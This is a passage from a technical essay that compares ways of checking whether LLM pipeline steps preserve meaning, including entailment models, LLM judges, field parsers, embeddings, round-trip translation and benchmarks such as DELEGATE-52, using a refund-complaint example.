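An entailment model takes two texts together and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. To test for equivalence, the operator runs it twice, with the texts swapped the second time, and requires both probabilities of entailment to be high. In symbols, texts A and B pass if

min(p(A ⇒ B), p(B ⇒ A)) ≥ t

for some threshold t. A summary needs a different test. It may leave things out but should not add any, so it passes if the source entails the summary, whatever happens in the other direction.

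In the refund case, the original reason entails the tidied one, but not vice versa. The one-way test for summaries therefore misses the error, while the two-way test would detect it with a good entailment model. If a step has to summarise, however, two-way entailment of the whole text would fail every time. The designers can instead write each item of required content as a short statement, such as "The second parcel is missing", and test whether the summary entails it.

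### LLM judges

An LLM judge takes both texts in its prompt and returns a verdict or a score. Unlike the other metrics, it can follow instructions about what counts as a difference. For example, a judge could defensibly answer "yes" when asked whether the two refund reasons mean roughly the same, but a capable one should answer "no" when asked whether both identify the same missing parcel. The prompt therefore needs to state R, the list of what must be preserved.

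*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used two LLM judges to approve rewritten texts under a rule that tolerated minor changes of meaning. When the researchers planted minor factual changes in rewrites that both judges had approved, 52% to 88% still passed. This is partly because the rule allowed minor changes, and some of the planted ones were trivial. But the judges were also inconsistent. When they saw approved, unmodified rewrites again in a new order, they approved only 86% to 94% of them. Judges this inconsistent would raise many false alarms at a handoff that processes many texts.

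### Parsers that compare fields

A parser turns a document into named fields, which a second program then compares one by one. For *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) wrote a parser for each of 52 document types. Their recipe parser extracts ingredients (with names, quantities and units), preparation steps and tips. Ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score, and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredients does not affect it.

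For the refund, such a parser would compute the four items of R directly. The parcel field would be blank for the tidied record and correct for "parcel 2 never arrived". This is the only metric here whose result is easy to predict for both rewrites. But with equal weights, the tidied record would still score 0.75, since three of its four fields match. A weighted sum suits a benchmark that measures how much content is lost, but a monitor should raise an alarm when any required field differs.

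Free text is harder to parse. A program that recognises "second parcel" and "parcel 2" may fail on "the one with the shoes" and return a blank, causing a false alarm. *SemMT* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2021) limits the problem to quantities and logical relations, such as "at least three" or "not containing". It translates sentences into regular expressions, which are formal patterns that a program can compare exactly. In a collection of 3.8 million sentences from news, finance and politics, only about 17% contained such phrases and so fell within the method's scope. Regular expressions could represent about nine in ten of those precisely.

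### How well the metrics agree with a parser

Laban and colleagues also tested how closely the generic metrics agree with their parsers. In their benchmark DELEGATE-52, a model edits a document and then has to undo the edit. They sampled 9,851 pairs of an original and its reconstruction from this benchmark, spread as evenly as possible over the 52 document types and the range of parser scores. For each metric they calculated Spearman's ρ, a rank correlation that is 1 if the metric and the parser put all the pairs in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

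Some pairs are easy because the reconstruction is empty or cut off halfway, which is wrong by any measure. Laban and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation on a hard subset of about 4,600 pairs, in which the reconstruction was 0.8 to 1.2 times as long as the original.

| Metric | ρ, all pairs | ρ, hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 as judge | 0.634 | 0.474 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.624 | about 0.40 |
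| Embedding model nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | 0.602 | about 0.40 |
| BERTScore | 0.413 | 0.284 |

Two OpenAI embedding models, edit distance, and the smaller judge GPT 5 Nano scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on all pairs. Nobody tested an entailment model.

On all pairs, the GPT 5.4 judge barely beat ROUGE-L, although it cost about $4 per 1,000 comparisons and ROUGE-L is free. The judge's lead was clearer on the hard subset, but with a ρ of 0.474 it accounted for only about 22% of the variation in the parsers' ranking. BERTScore's poor result is weak evidence against token matching as a method, because the version used can process only 512 tokens. Most of the documents had 2,000 to 5,000, so it compared only the first 10% to 25% of a typical document. A fair test would have split the documents into sections first.

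The metrics also erred in opposite directions. Edit distance and ROUGE-L gave low scores to many documents that the parsers rated highly, because the model had changed the wording or layout without changing the content. Embeddings and judges gave high scores to damaged documents that looked much like the originals. As monitors, string metrics would therefore tend to raise false alarms, while embeddings and judges would tend to miss errors. The refund example only partly fits, since ROUGE-L also misses the lost word. But in a long document, harmless rewording adds up, and string metrics penalise all of it.

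The comparison uses the researchers' own parser as its reference, and they did not collect human ratings of the same pairs. They did check that the scores fell in proportion when they removed known parts of documents, and they acknowledge that a parser can overlook aspects of a document. If a judge correctly lowers its score for an error that the parser doesn't cover, its correlation with the parser still falls. A judge might also reasonably weight errors differently from the parser, for example by treating one wrong oven temperature as worse than three missing tips.

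In software design, *Comparing Domain-Model Similarity Metrics Against Human Expert Ratings* (2026) tested element-by-element metrics against experts' ratings of 39 pairs of domain models, which are diagrams of the classes, attributes and relationships in a planned piece of software. Correlations between five automatic metrics and the experts' ratings ranged from −0.13 to 0.65. One metric matched elements by name, so it could not match a class that a designer had merged into another, although the experts recognised the merger. The DELEGATE-52 parsers are different and may be much better, but 0.474 still should not be read as the judge's agreement with the truth.

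The sample also differs from ordinary traffic because it includes as many ruined documents as nearly perfect ones, which are easy to tell apart. In a working pipeline, most outputs are close to correct, and a monitor has to distinguish a perfect record from one with a single wrong value. Tests with small planted changes show more about how well it can do this.

### Changed numbers

Embeddings represent numbers poorly. For *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 finance questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave Alice a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. Across 13 embedding models, the right answer had the higher cosine similarity to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built on LLMs reached 56% and older designs 51%. Accuracy also depended on the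 number's format and was 62% for numbers like 0.8 and 50% for four-digit whole numbers.

In this task, the model has to register that a number has changed and also place 20% above 15% and 5% below it. Opitz and Michail used a simpler task, checking whether 24 models placed short phrases such as "2 metres" closer to "2.5 metres" than to "7 metres". The models got 68% of these comparisons right on average, and the best got 75%. Both of the models examined in detail rated 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" look alike. Larger and newer models were not clearly better. Training an extra layer to extract the quantity from the vectors raised the average rank correlation by only 3 points out of 100.

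Unit conversions have the reverse problem. One metre and 100 centimetres should have a cosine similarity of 1, but no conversion stayed close to 1 across the range of quantities in either model. An embedding threshold could therefore pass a change from 200 g to 800 g and flag a change from 200 g to 0.2 kg. The difference between a €120 refund and a €40 refund is too important to check with cosine similarity. A few lines of code can extract the amounts, convert the units and compare them exactly.

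### Changed names and relations

The evidence on names is more favourable to the older metrics. *Semantic-KG* (Wei, Morrell and colleagues, 2025) tested metrics on passages generated from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as triples such as "Henry VIII – child – Elizabeth I". The researchers replaced or deleted entities in one set of copies and relations in another, then had a language model write each version, including the original, as a passage of roughly 90 to 200 words. The metrics had to distinguish pairs of passages that described the same graph from pairs that described an original and an altered copy. Each kind made up half of the test pairs.

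No method was best in every case. Traditional metrics outperformed most of the LLM judges on deleted entities. Many methods did worse on altered relations, such as a drug that "decreases" an effect instead of increasing it, and there the judges, especially GPT-4o, matched or beat the traditional metrics. Results also varied by subject, with BERTScore performing best on a dataset about which species eat or pollinate which, and ROUGE doing poorly on altered relations in finance.

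The good results for names warrant some caution. The researchers altered between one entity and 70% of the entities in a graph, so many altered passages differed from the originals in several places, which makes the changes easier for a string metric to detect. A single wrong name in a long record is harder to detect. The researchers also chose the threshold for each traditional metric on similar data, which gave these metrics an advantage over the judges. The judges were models like GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now well out of date.

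### Negations, obligations and hedges

A negation can change an embedding less than a harmless phrase does. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. The effect depends on the words involved. Cao and colleagues found that Sentence-BERT, an early embedding model, scored one pair of sentences that differed in "include" and "exclude" as only 40% similar, but another that differed in "at least" and "at most" as 93% similar.

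In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a monitor of this kind that was already in use. It compared rewritten instructions with the originals and raised an alarm if the cosine similarity fell below 0.60. It caught none of the 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction. One of these edits changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients who report chest tightness, and scored 0.9608. The lowest score among the 56 was 0.832, well above the threshold. The monitor also passed all 15 faithful rewrites, so it approved every rewrite in the test.

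A higher threshold would not have made the metric reliable. Even with the threshold tuned on the test data, the average of its success rates on broken and faithful rewrites was at most 58%. Frias also calculated the AUROC for each kind of edit, the probability that a randomly chosen broken rewrite gets a lower similarity score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a lower value means the broken rewrites tended to score as more similar to the original than the faithful ones did. Frias used two sets of instructions, the second written in a separate session without access to the first.

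| Kind of edit | AUROC, original set | AUROC, separate set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted condition | 0.480 | 0.467 |

This happens because reversing an instruction usually takes only one word. In these texts, a reversal shared about 72% of its vocabulary with the original, while a faithful restatement in fresh words shared about 6%. A score that follows the wording will therefore favour the reversal. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine embedding setups separated them fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90, so some embeddings do capture negation. However, the best threshold shifted by a median of 0.26 depending on how much of the wording had changed, and a monitor with one fixed threshold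 cannot adjust for that.

An entailment model used in place of the embedding had an AUROC of 0.831 on the original set but 0.533 on the separate one. The separate set contained only 40 rewrites, and the confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the model might still be moderately useful. Other evidence on models that process both texts together is more encouraging. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) tested whether search models can match a query to the right one of two documents that differ in a negation. Models that embed each text separately mostly did poorly, while all those that process both together, except an entailment model, did well on nearly all types of negation.

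Frias's study is small, covering one deployed system and short instructions generated by one model and labelled by one person. The finding that the monitor never raised an alarm is solid for that system, but the exact AUROC values are much less certain. The problem probably extends beyond that system, because none of the four software test suites that Frias examined contained a pair of texts with similar wording and opposite meanings. LlamaIndex, a popular toolkit for LLM applications, includes a component that accepts an answer as correct if its cosine similarity to the reference is at least 0.8. On Frias's texts, it accepted between 43% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding model.

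### How sensitive LLM judges are

Language models used as judges can also miss small changes. *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025) asked language models to rate the similarity of two radiology reports that differed in one negation, for example "broken arm" and "no broken arm". Llama 3.1 performed best but still often scored such pairs too high, and the researchers turned to a method that extracts and compares medical terms.

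*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this more systematically with two quantities. S is the share of harmless edits that leave a judge's verdict unchanged, and R (not the extraction function above) is the share of meaning-changing edits that change the verdict. In error detection terms, 1 − S is the false-alarm rate and R is the recall. Both are necessary because a judge that always gives the same verdict has a perfect S of 1 but an R of 0.

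The judges had to grade whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Three human annotators decided which edits really made a claim stronger or broader, and the study kept 246 of those and 96 harmless edits. Seven judges, most of them small models, had an average S of 0.945 and an average R of 0.319. They missed about two thirds of the changes that people could see. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, with an R of 0.561. Detection depended on the kind of change:

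- strengthening a quantifier, for example from "some" to "most": 44.5%
- removing the conditions under which an effect was observed: 37.9%
- adding an intensifier such as "substantially": 23.5%
- removing a hedge: 21.0%

The low figure for hedges is a concern for pipelines, where models often drop them.

At these rates, a judge checking the refund records discussed earlier, where 100 out of 10,000 are corrupt, would catch 32 of the corrupt records and raise about 545 false alarms. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a comparison of two texts, because Chen and colleagues' judges graded each claim separately. Seeing both versions side by side should make a missing "may" easier to spot. Larger models would presumably do better too. The result is most useful as a warning about how people validate judges. Most earlier tests checked only whether a verdict stays the same under harmless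 edits, and a judge can pass those tests while missing most real changes.

### Changed wording without changed behaviour

A metric can also react to a large change in wording that has no consequences. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six models 50 programming problems and altered the statements step by step, for example by replacing "characters" with "phonemes". Each model wrote code and a short explanation of its reasoning. At every step, the researchers embedded the explanation with Sentence-BERT and measured its cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) from the explanation for the unaltered problem. They considered a distance above about 0.30 noticeable to a human reader.

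If an operator had used a distance of 0.30 or more as an alarm for changed code, most of the alarms would have been false, because more than half of the explanations that had drifted that far came with code that still passed its tests. Much of the drift came from just replacing the function's descriptive name with a neutral placeholder, which moved the median explanation by about 0.24 before any technical terms had changed.

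However, code that passed the tests was not necessarily right. The tests were for the original problems, and some of the alterations should have led to different code. When the code for one of those altered problems passed, the model had reused the old solution while describing the new task. The distance correctly reflected the change in the explanation, but the code should have changed too. The experiment shows that the distance between two explanations is a poor predictor of whether the code behaves differently, but it doesn't give a false-alarm rate for a pipeline in which the task stays the same. The models date from mid-2025.

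## Round-trip translation as a test of meaning

Most of the metrics in the previous section need both texts in the same language. Suppose the shop's payments department is in Germany, and a step in the refund chain translates complaints for it. "Did not receive the second parcel" and "hat das zweite Paket nicht erhalten" mean the same, but they have no words in common, so ROUGE-L gives the pair a score of 0. A round trip gets around this problem. A second translator turns the German back into English, and a metric or a judge compares the result with the customer's own words. If F stands for the forward translation and B for the back-translation, the test compares the original x with

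x̂ = B(F(x))

Round-trip translation needs no reference translation, and the comparison takes place in one language. A judge that is good at English can score a round trip through Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, without knowing any Dzongkha. But x̂ depends on both F and B, while the operator only wants to know about F.

### From questionnaires to translation software

In *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970), Richard Brislin established back-translation as a way to validate questionnaires. Psychologists who compare answers from several countries need each question to mean the same thing in every language, and they often can't read all the languages. When the translators are human, a researcher who finds a discrepancy can ask both translators about it.

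Machine translation made round trips easy, and people began using them to judge translation software. Harold Somers objected in *Round-Trip Translation: What Is It Good For?* (2005) that the result doesn't establish the quality of the forward translation, since a poor one can still come back matching the source, and the errors in a bad round trip may have arisen on the way back. Crone, Power and Weldon (2020), in *Quality Estimation Using Round-Trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*, recount that researchers came to call the method "good for nothing". In 2006, van Zaanen and Zwarts tried using several translation programs for the return leg to reduce the effect of any one program's errors, and still advised against the method.

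Much of this early evidence relied on BLEU, a metric that counts the short word sequences two texts share. Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, argue that BLEU was the wrong tool because it penalises harmless rewording. In one of their examples, "it won't change students' behaviour instantly" came back as "it will not change student behavior immediately". BLEU ranked this 1,947th out of 1,997 round trips, while BERTScore placed it near the middle. Somers had also wanted to repeat the experiments with human ratings. Aiken and Park collected such ratings in 2010 and found that people's scores for round trips correlated with their scores for the one-way translations.

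### Good at ranking systems, poor at judging sentences

Moon and colleagues then tested whether the method would work with newer metrics. They took translations in 15 language directions from the neural systems entered in WMT19, a 2019 translation competition. They translated these back into the source language with Google Translate and used several metrics to compare the results with the originals. Human raters had already scored the forward translations.

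The table shows average correlations with those human scores. For whole systems, the measure is Pearson's correlation, which is 1 if the metric's scores plotted against the human scores lie on a rising straight line. For sentences, it is the share of pairs of translations that the metric ranks as the humans did, minus the share that it ranks the opposite way.

| Metric | Systems, into English | Systems, out of English | Sentences, into English | Sentences, out of English |
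|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU against a human reference | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| BLEU on the round trip | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| BERTScore on the round trip | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

BERTScore made round trips more useful for comparing systems. For English to German, with 22 systems, its correlation reached 0.95. Any reasonably good back-translator gave similar results. The correlation stayed between 0.93 and 0.96 across six German–English translators, and fell only for two versions at an early stage of training, to 0.86 and 0.79. However, it was much lower for some other language pairs, at 0.34 for English to Lithuanian and 0.07 for English to Chinese. When the researchers compared only the best systems, the correlations generally fell towards zero or below.

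The results for sentences are far weaker. A value of 0.12 means that the round trip identified the better of two translations 56% of the time, and 0.27 means 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even for English to German, the value was only 0.19. Reference-based BLEU didn't do well on sentences either, so part of the problem is that human scores for single sentences are hard to predict.

Crone and colleagues ran a similar test on 7,000 English–German sentence pairs and found correlations between 0.05 and 0.11, depending on the metric. For English–Chinese, the correlation was 0.25, slightly above the competition baseline of 0.19. They blame some of the failures on the human ratings. For example, raters gave 87 out of 100 to a German sentence that just repeated the name "Wakan Tanka", while its round-trip score was rightly far below average.

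In another case, the raters gave 13 points to a sentence about a wrestler who "vacated" a title, in which "vacated" came back as "left". Crone and colleagues consider that score too harsh. But the German verb, "verließ", describes leaving a place or a person and doesn't work for a title, so the raters may have noticed a mistake that is hard to see in the English.

Zhuo, Xu and colleagues also defended the method in a later study, *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (2023). In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) cite that study alongside Moon and colleagues for the view that older statistical systems could score well just by copying words, an important flaw that neural systems lack. However, some "translations" in the data that Crone and colleagues used were still exact copies of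 the English, mostly where a sentence consisted of names or titles such as "The Wind that Shakes the Barley". These sentences received perfect scores because the back-translator had nothing to change.

### Errors that a matching round trip hides

Suppose the customer writes "your courier dropped the ball". A word-for-word German version, "Ihr Kurier hat den Ball fallen lassen", means that the courier dropped an actual ball, so the clerk in payments may think the shop had sold one. But the correct English for that German sentence is "your courier dropped the ball", so the round trip returns the customer's exact words. A better back-translator wouldn't reveal the error, because the back-translation is already correct.

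Distinctions that only the intermediate language makes can vanish in the same way. In the example about students' behaviour, the system wrote "Schüler" (school pupils), while the human reference had "Studenten" (university students). Both translate back as "students", so a reader of the English can't tell which one the context called for.

A back-translator can also repair an error. Moon and colleagues suggest that some of theirs may have done this, giving the example of "Kim Jong Un" becoming "Kim" in the translation and "Kim Jong Un" again on the way back. In the refund chain, the German might mention a coat that arrived and then say only that "das Paket" ("the parcel") is missing. A fluent back-translator could well write "the other parcel", because that makes the story coherent. The English would then look fine, but the German record that the next step reads would still lack that detail.

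Finally, the second translation can reverse a mistake in the first and so hide it. The German word "eventuell" looks like "eventually" but means "possibly". A model that treated the two words as equivalent would turn "the parcel will eventually arrive" into a German sentence that says it may arrive, then translate this back into the original. A different model that translated "eventuell" correctly would return "the parcel may arrive" and expose the error. Current models are unlikely to get this word wrong, but the same thing can happen with rarer words or in languages they translate less well.

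### Errors that a failed round trip cannot locate

Call the probability that a translation preserves all the required content of a complaint its fidelity. Suppose the forward translation has a fidelity of f = 0.98 and the back-translation b = 0.95. If the errors are independent and never cancel out, the share of complaints that survive the round trip is

f · b = 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.93

An operator who read the round-trip score as the fidelity of the forward translation would conclude that the forward translator damages 7% of complaints, when the true figure is 2%. Swapping the two values would give the same product, so the operator can't tell from the round-trip score alone which translator is weaker.

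The effect on alarms is worse. Out of 10,000 complaints, the forward translation damages 200. The back-translation then damages 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490. If every damaged text triggers an alarm, there are 690 alarms, but the German was good in 490 of them, so the alarm's precision is 29%.

This still assumes that every forward error is visible in the returned English. If a share h of them is hidden, for any of the reasons above, then

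recall = 1 − h

precision = (1 − f)(1 − h) / [(1 − f)(1 − h) + f(1 − b)]

With h = 0.5, the check catches 100 of the 200 bad translations, and its precision drops to 17%. But the share of round trips that match the original rises from 93.1% to 94.1%, so the chain appears to have improved.

A second back-translator can reduce false alarms, but there is a trade-off. The table assumes that each back-translator hides half of the forward errors, independently of the other, and that the comparison makes no mistakes.

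| When the alarm sounds | Bad translations caught, of 200 | Good translations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only back-translation differs from the original | 100 | 490 | 17% |
| Both back-translations differ | 50 | about 25 | 67% |
| Either back-translation differs | 150 | about 956 | 14% |

Requiring both back-translations to differ removes nearly all the false alarms, but an error is then missed if either back-translator repairs it. In practice the benefit would be smaller than in the table, because any competent back-translator would return the literal idiom intact, and two models that learned from similar text probably share some mistakes.

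A round trip can fail when neither translator has made a mistake. Cao and colleagues, whose SemMT uses round trips to get both sentences into one language, point out that nouns in Chinese and Japanese have the same form in the singular and the plural. A complaint about missing "parcels" could therefore come back from Chinese as one about a missing "parcel", although the Chinese was correct. In such cases some of the loss comes from the choice of language, and even a better back-translator would have to guess whether the noun was plural.

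### The Lost in Translation benchmark

Skorobogat and colleagues use round trips to compare current language models. Their benchmark, Lost in Translation, has 200 English texts, including research abstracts, everyday conversation and slang. The model under test translates each text through four languages and back into English, doing all five translations itself. Each text makes eight of these round trips, each with a different sequence of languages, which gives 1,600 samples. The East Asian sequence, for example, runs through Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian.

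Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then compares the final English with the original and lists the errors. It deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text passes if it scores at least 80, which is lenient for a payment record because a text could pass with four major errors, a category that includes changes of meaning. Losing the word "second" would probably count as one major error and leave a score of 95.

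The table gives mean scores for four of the strongest models. Three sequences consist of high-resource languages, which have a lot of training text. The two low-resource sequences include languages with much less, such as Hausa and Amharic in the African sequence and Quechua and Guarani in the South American one.

| Model | High-resource average | African sequence | South American sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
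| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 84.4 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, with reasoning | 88.9 | 58.5 | 28.9 |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 88.5 | 49.1 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 87.6 | 74.8 | 3.5 |

All of these except Gemini 3 Flash are open models, whose weights anyone can download. The best open models scored above 88 on the high-resource sequences, but none averaged more than 43.7 on the two low-resource ones. The scores behind these averages varied widely. Gemma 4 did fairly well on the African languages but failed almost completely on the South American ones. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge that the design can't show which language in a sequence caused the damage.

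The pass rate also varied with the kind of text. Averaged over all 22 model configurations, it was 62% for texts that tested basic logical meaning and 31% for informal texts. Many customer complaints are closer to the informal texts.

To test whether round-trip scores reflect how well models serve real users, the researchers compared them with ratings from LMArena, a website where people rate the answers of different models. The rank correlation was 0.94. This comparison used simple round trips through seven widely spoken languages instead of the four-language sequences, and covered only six configurations: Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B, each with and without reasoning. With six items, a rank correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbours. That is encouraging, and a well-known test based on translated maths problems had a correlation of about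 −0.09 with the same ratings. But three model families are a small sample, and LMArena measures which answers people prefer, so the correlation isn't evidence that a round trip would detect a single wrong amount in an otherwise pleasant translation.

Skorobogat and colleagues also address Somers's objection. They wrote 60 sentences with idioms, ambiguous words and other features that traditionally cause trouble, and ran them through the same eight sequences. The models ranked in nearly the same order as on the main benchmark, with a correlation of 0.95. The researchers also read some of the translations and found that stronger models often preserved awkward or overly literal phrases instead of correcting them. They conclude that the old criticisms largely don't apply to modern round-trip translation.

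This is good evidence against one of those criticisms, since a model that preserves awkward phrasing is less likely to repair an error on the way back. But it makes the problem with idioms worse. If a model translates "dropped the ball" literally and keeps the literal wording on the way back, the English idiom returns intact. A stable ranking doesn't rule this out, because the same models could be best at both correct translation and faithful copying. To find out, someone would have to check the intermediate translations against the scores, but the benchmark's judge is given only the English.

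### M-GATE and its human validation

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) uses a simpler round trip with more careful judging. For each of 29 languages, a model translates the same 100 English texts, most of them a single sentence, into that language and straight back. The same model does both translations, but in separate requests, so it can't look up the original on the way back. Because each round trip uses only one other language, a low score concerns that language, although it doesn't show which of the two translations failed.

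Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score the returned text from 1 to 5. For all but the six simplest texts, they also receive a written statement of the meaning that must be preserved, which serves the same purpose as R in the refund chain. A judge with this statement can accept "raining heavily" for "raining cats and dogs" while penalising the loss of an implied accusation.

The researchers checked these judges against people. Three professional linguists scored 300 round trips, and their average score correlated with the judges' average at 0.78. Agreement between a single judge and a single linguist was lower, at about 0.65, compared with 0.71 between two linguists. Agreement was about the same for high-resource and low-resource languages, which supports the idea that comparing English with English avoids the judges' weakness in other languages. However, the sample contained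 equal numbers of bad, middling and good round trips, whereas most ordinary output scores near the top. As with the DELEGATE-52 comparison, agreement may therefore be lower on ordinary output.

The linguists saw the same material as the judges, which did not include the intermediate translation. The validation therefore shows that the judges compare two English texts about as well as people do, but not how often a high score goes with a bad translation. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge this and note that someone who knew the intermediate language might spot a literal translation that becomes fluent English when translated back.

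The benchmark covers 53 models in 82 configurations. On the 50 hardest texts, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1, GPT-5.5 did best with 0.82. The average across all models was 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian. While looking for difficult material, the researchers found that numbers, dates and idioms nearly always came back intact. Models most consistently lost information about who did what. For example, "she dismissed his concerns" might return as "the concerns were dismissed". A near-perfect score on idioms is hard to interpret because both good and literal translations can produce it.

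Scores on both benchmarks drop steeply for languages with little training text, and enabling reasoning usually raises them. Burkert and colleagues found that reasoning improved translation in all 27 comparisons they made. Skorobogat and colleagues list as a key finding that reasoning often hurts, especially with informal text, but in their overall results it raised the pass rate for five of the seven models they tested with and without it.

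### Comparing systems and checking one handoff

An engineer choosing a translation model can use round trips offline, on a few hundred sample texts. If the same back-translator handles every candidate's output, its errors affect them all in roughly the same way. In the simple model above, f₁ · b is greater than f₂ · b exactly when f₁ is greater than f₂, so the ranking is correct even if b is unknown. Averaging over many texts also reduces the effect of chance errors. This explains how a method can reach a correlation of 0.95 for systems and 0.19 for sentences on the same language pair. Both 2026 benchmarks let each model do its own back-translation, so they rank models on forward and back-translation combined.

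Neither advantage exists at a live handoff. There is only one complaint, and a good average score for the system is weak evidence of whether the back-translator damaged it.

A live check first needs an invertible step, one that lets all the required content be recovered from its output. Translation comes close for most content, but summarising and rounding remove information by design. No inverse can restore that information, so the comparison has to ignore those losses.

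The back-translator's errors also have to be independent of the forward translator's. Using a different model makes a shared mistake, such as the one with "eventuell", less likely. The back-translator must not have access to the original either, even through a shared conversation history or a stored summary of the case. Otherwise it can fill in "second" from that source, and the check will pass a German record that lacks the word. Independence doesn't prevent errors like the literal idiom from passing, so the German text needs another check if idioms are common.

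An operator can measure how well such a check works before relying on it. The operator can back-translate translations that a bilingual person has approved to find the false-alarm rate, then plant known errors in others, such as a missing "second" or a wrong name, to find how many the back-translation hides. Neither benchmark reports either figure, although Burkert and colleagues have stored all the intermediate translations and say they may analyse them later.

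Code can compare order numbers and sums directly once it allows for German decimal notation, so they don't need a round trip. The round trip is useful for content that changes form in translation, such as which parcel is missing and how certain the customer is about it. If the returned English differs on one of these points, the shop should check the German next and correct the record only if the German already contains the error.

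## Round trips through document edits and code

Many tasks besides translation have an inverse. A model can describe a piece of code in words and then write code from the description, or split a ledger into several files and merge them again. Here too, the test compares the end result with the original and needs no reference for the stage in between. The comparison is easier for code and structured files than for prose, because a program can run the code or read the fields.

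### Code that has to behave the same

*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) distinguishes two standards for code. Compressed code must match the original character for character after decompression. When code is rebuilt from a description, it only has to behave like the original, so variable names and the order of statements can change. Checking this requires a way to tell whether two programs behave alike, and no general procedure can do that for every pair.

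Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, relied on unit tests, the small programs that developers write to check their own code. A model described a passage of code in at most 128 characters. The researchers then replaced the passage with this description and had the same model write the missing code. If x is the passage, y a description of it and x̂ the code written from y, the round-trip correctness is the average

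RTC(x) = E_y E_x̂ [sim(x, x̂)]

over the descriptions and programs that the model might produce. Here sim is 1 if x̂ passes all the unit tests and 0 if it fails any. Three descriptions per passage, with one program written from each, gave an estimate.

Sometimes a function hardly needs a description because the surrounding code shows what it should do, as with a function called "is_palindrome". Allamanis and colleagues therefore repeated the second step with the uninformative comment "TODO: Implement." and subtracted that score from the first to get what they call the forward lift. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, DeepSeek-Coder 33B had a round-trip score of 40.2% and a lift of 30.4 points, so it got about 10% of the functions right without any description. PaLM 2-S scored 8.3% with a lift of −0.2, which means its descriptions contributed nothing.

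The same subtraction can expose a leak in a pipeline. In the refund chain, an operator could run the back-translation with the German text left blank. If "the second parcel" still appears in the output, the model is getting it from somewhere else, and the round trip isn't testing the German.

Across seven models, the round-trip scores correlated at 0.96 with the share of HumanEval problems that each model solved from a human-written description. As with translation, round trips rank models well. But unit tests are an incomplete measure of behaviour. When the researchers collected further passages from open-source projects, they discarded every passage whose deletion left all test results unchanged. This removed about 40% of the candidates, even though the tests ran that code. If a round trip had lost one of those passages entirely, the tests would not have detected it.

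### Several round trips in a row

Hong, Yu and You (2025), in *ConsistencyChecker*, chained up to three round trips. Some translated text into a language such as French, German or Spanish and back. Others changed a program, for example by replacing a multiplication with repeated addition, and then changed it back. Each original branched into a tree, with one branch for every pair of operations, which helps to locate a failure. In one tree, Qwen2.5 7B shortened a paragraph from about 290 tokens to about 40 in the round trip through French, and all later versions on that branch were as bad or worse. The German and Spanish branches stayed close to the original.

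Most models' scores fell as the chains got longer, but Llama 3.1 70B scored higher on programs after three round trips than after two. Hong and colleagues suggest that it may have found and fixed bugs introduced at an intermediate step. A comparison made only at the end would miss bugs that had already been fixed.

### How DELEGATE-52 works

DELEGATE-52, the benchmark whose parsers were used earlier as the standard for judging generic metrics, applies chained round trips to 52 kinds of documents, including recipes, subtitles and crystal structures. Laban and colleagues at Microsoft published it in April 2026. Each of its 310 work environments contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten pairs of editing instructions, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the edits don't need, like those in an ordinary work folder.

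One environment uses the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. A forward instruction tells the model to split the ledger into separate files by expense category, and the inverse tells it to merge the files in date order. Three invented entries are enough to follow the process:

```
2025-03-02  Venue deposit   Events  400.00
2025-03-05  Train tickets   Travel   86.50
2025-03-05  Name badges     Events   31.20
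```

The split should produce an events file with two entries and a travel file with one. The model then merges the files in a new session, where it sees them and the new instruction but not the original ledger. If the split dropped the name badges, the model has nothing to restore them from. A parser then reads the entries in the merged ledger and compares them with those in the original.

Let s be the original document and ŝₙ the version after n round trips. The reconstruction score after k interactions is

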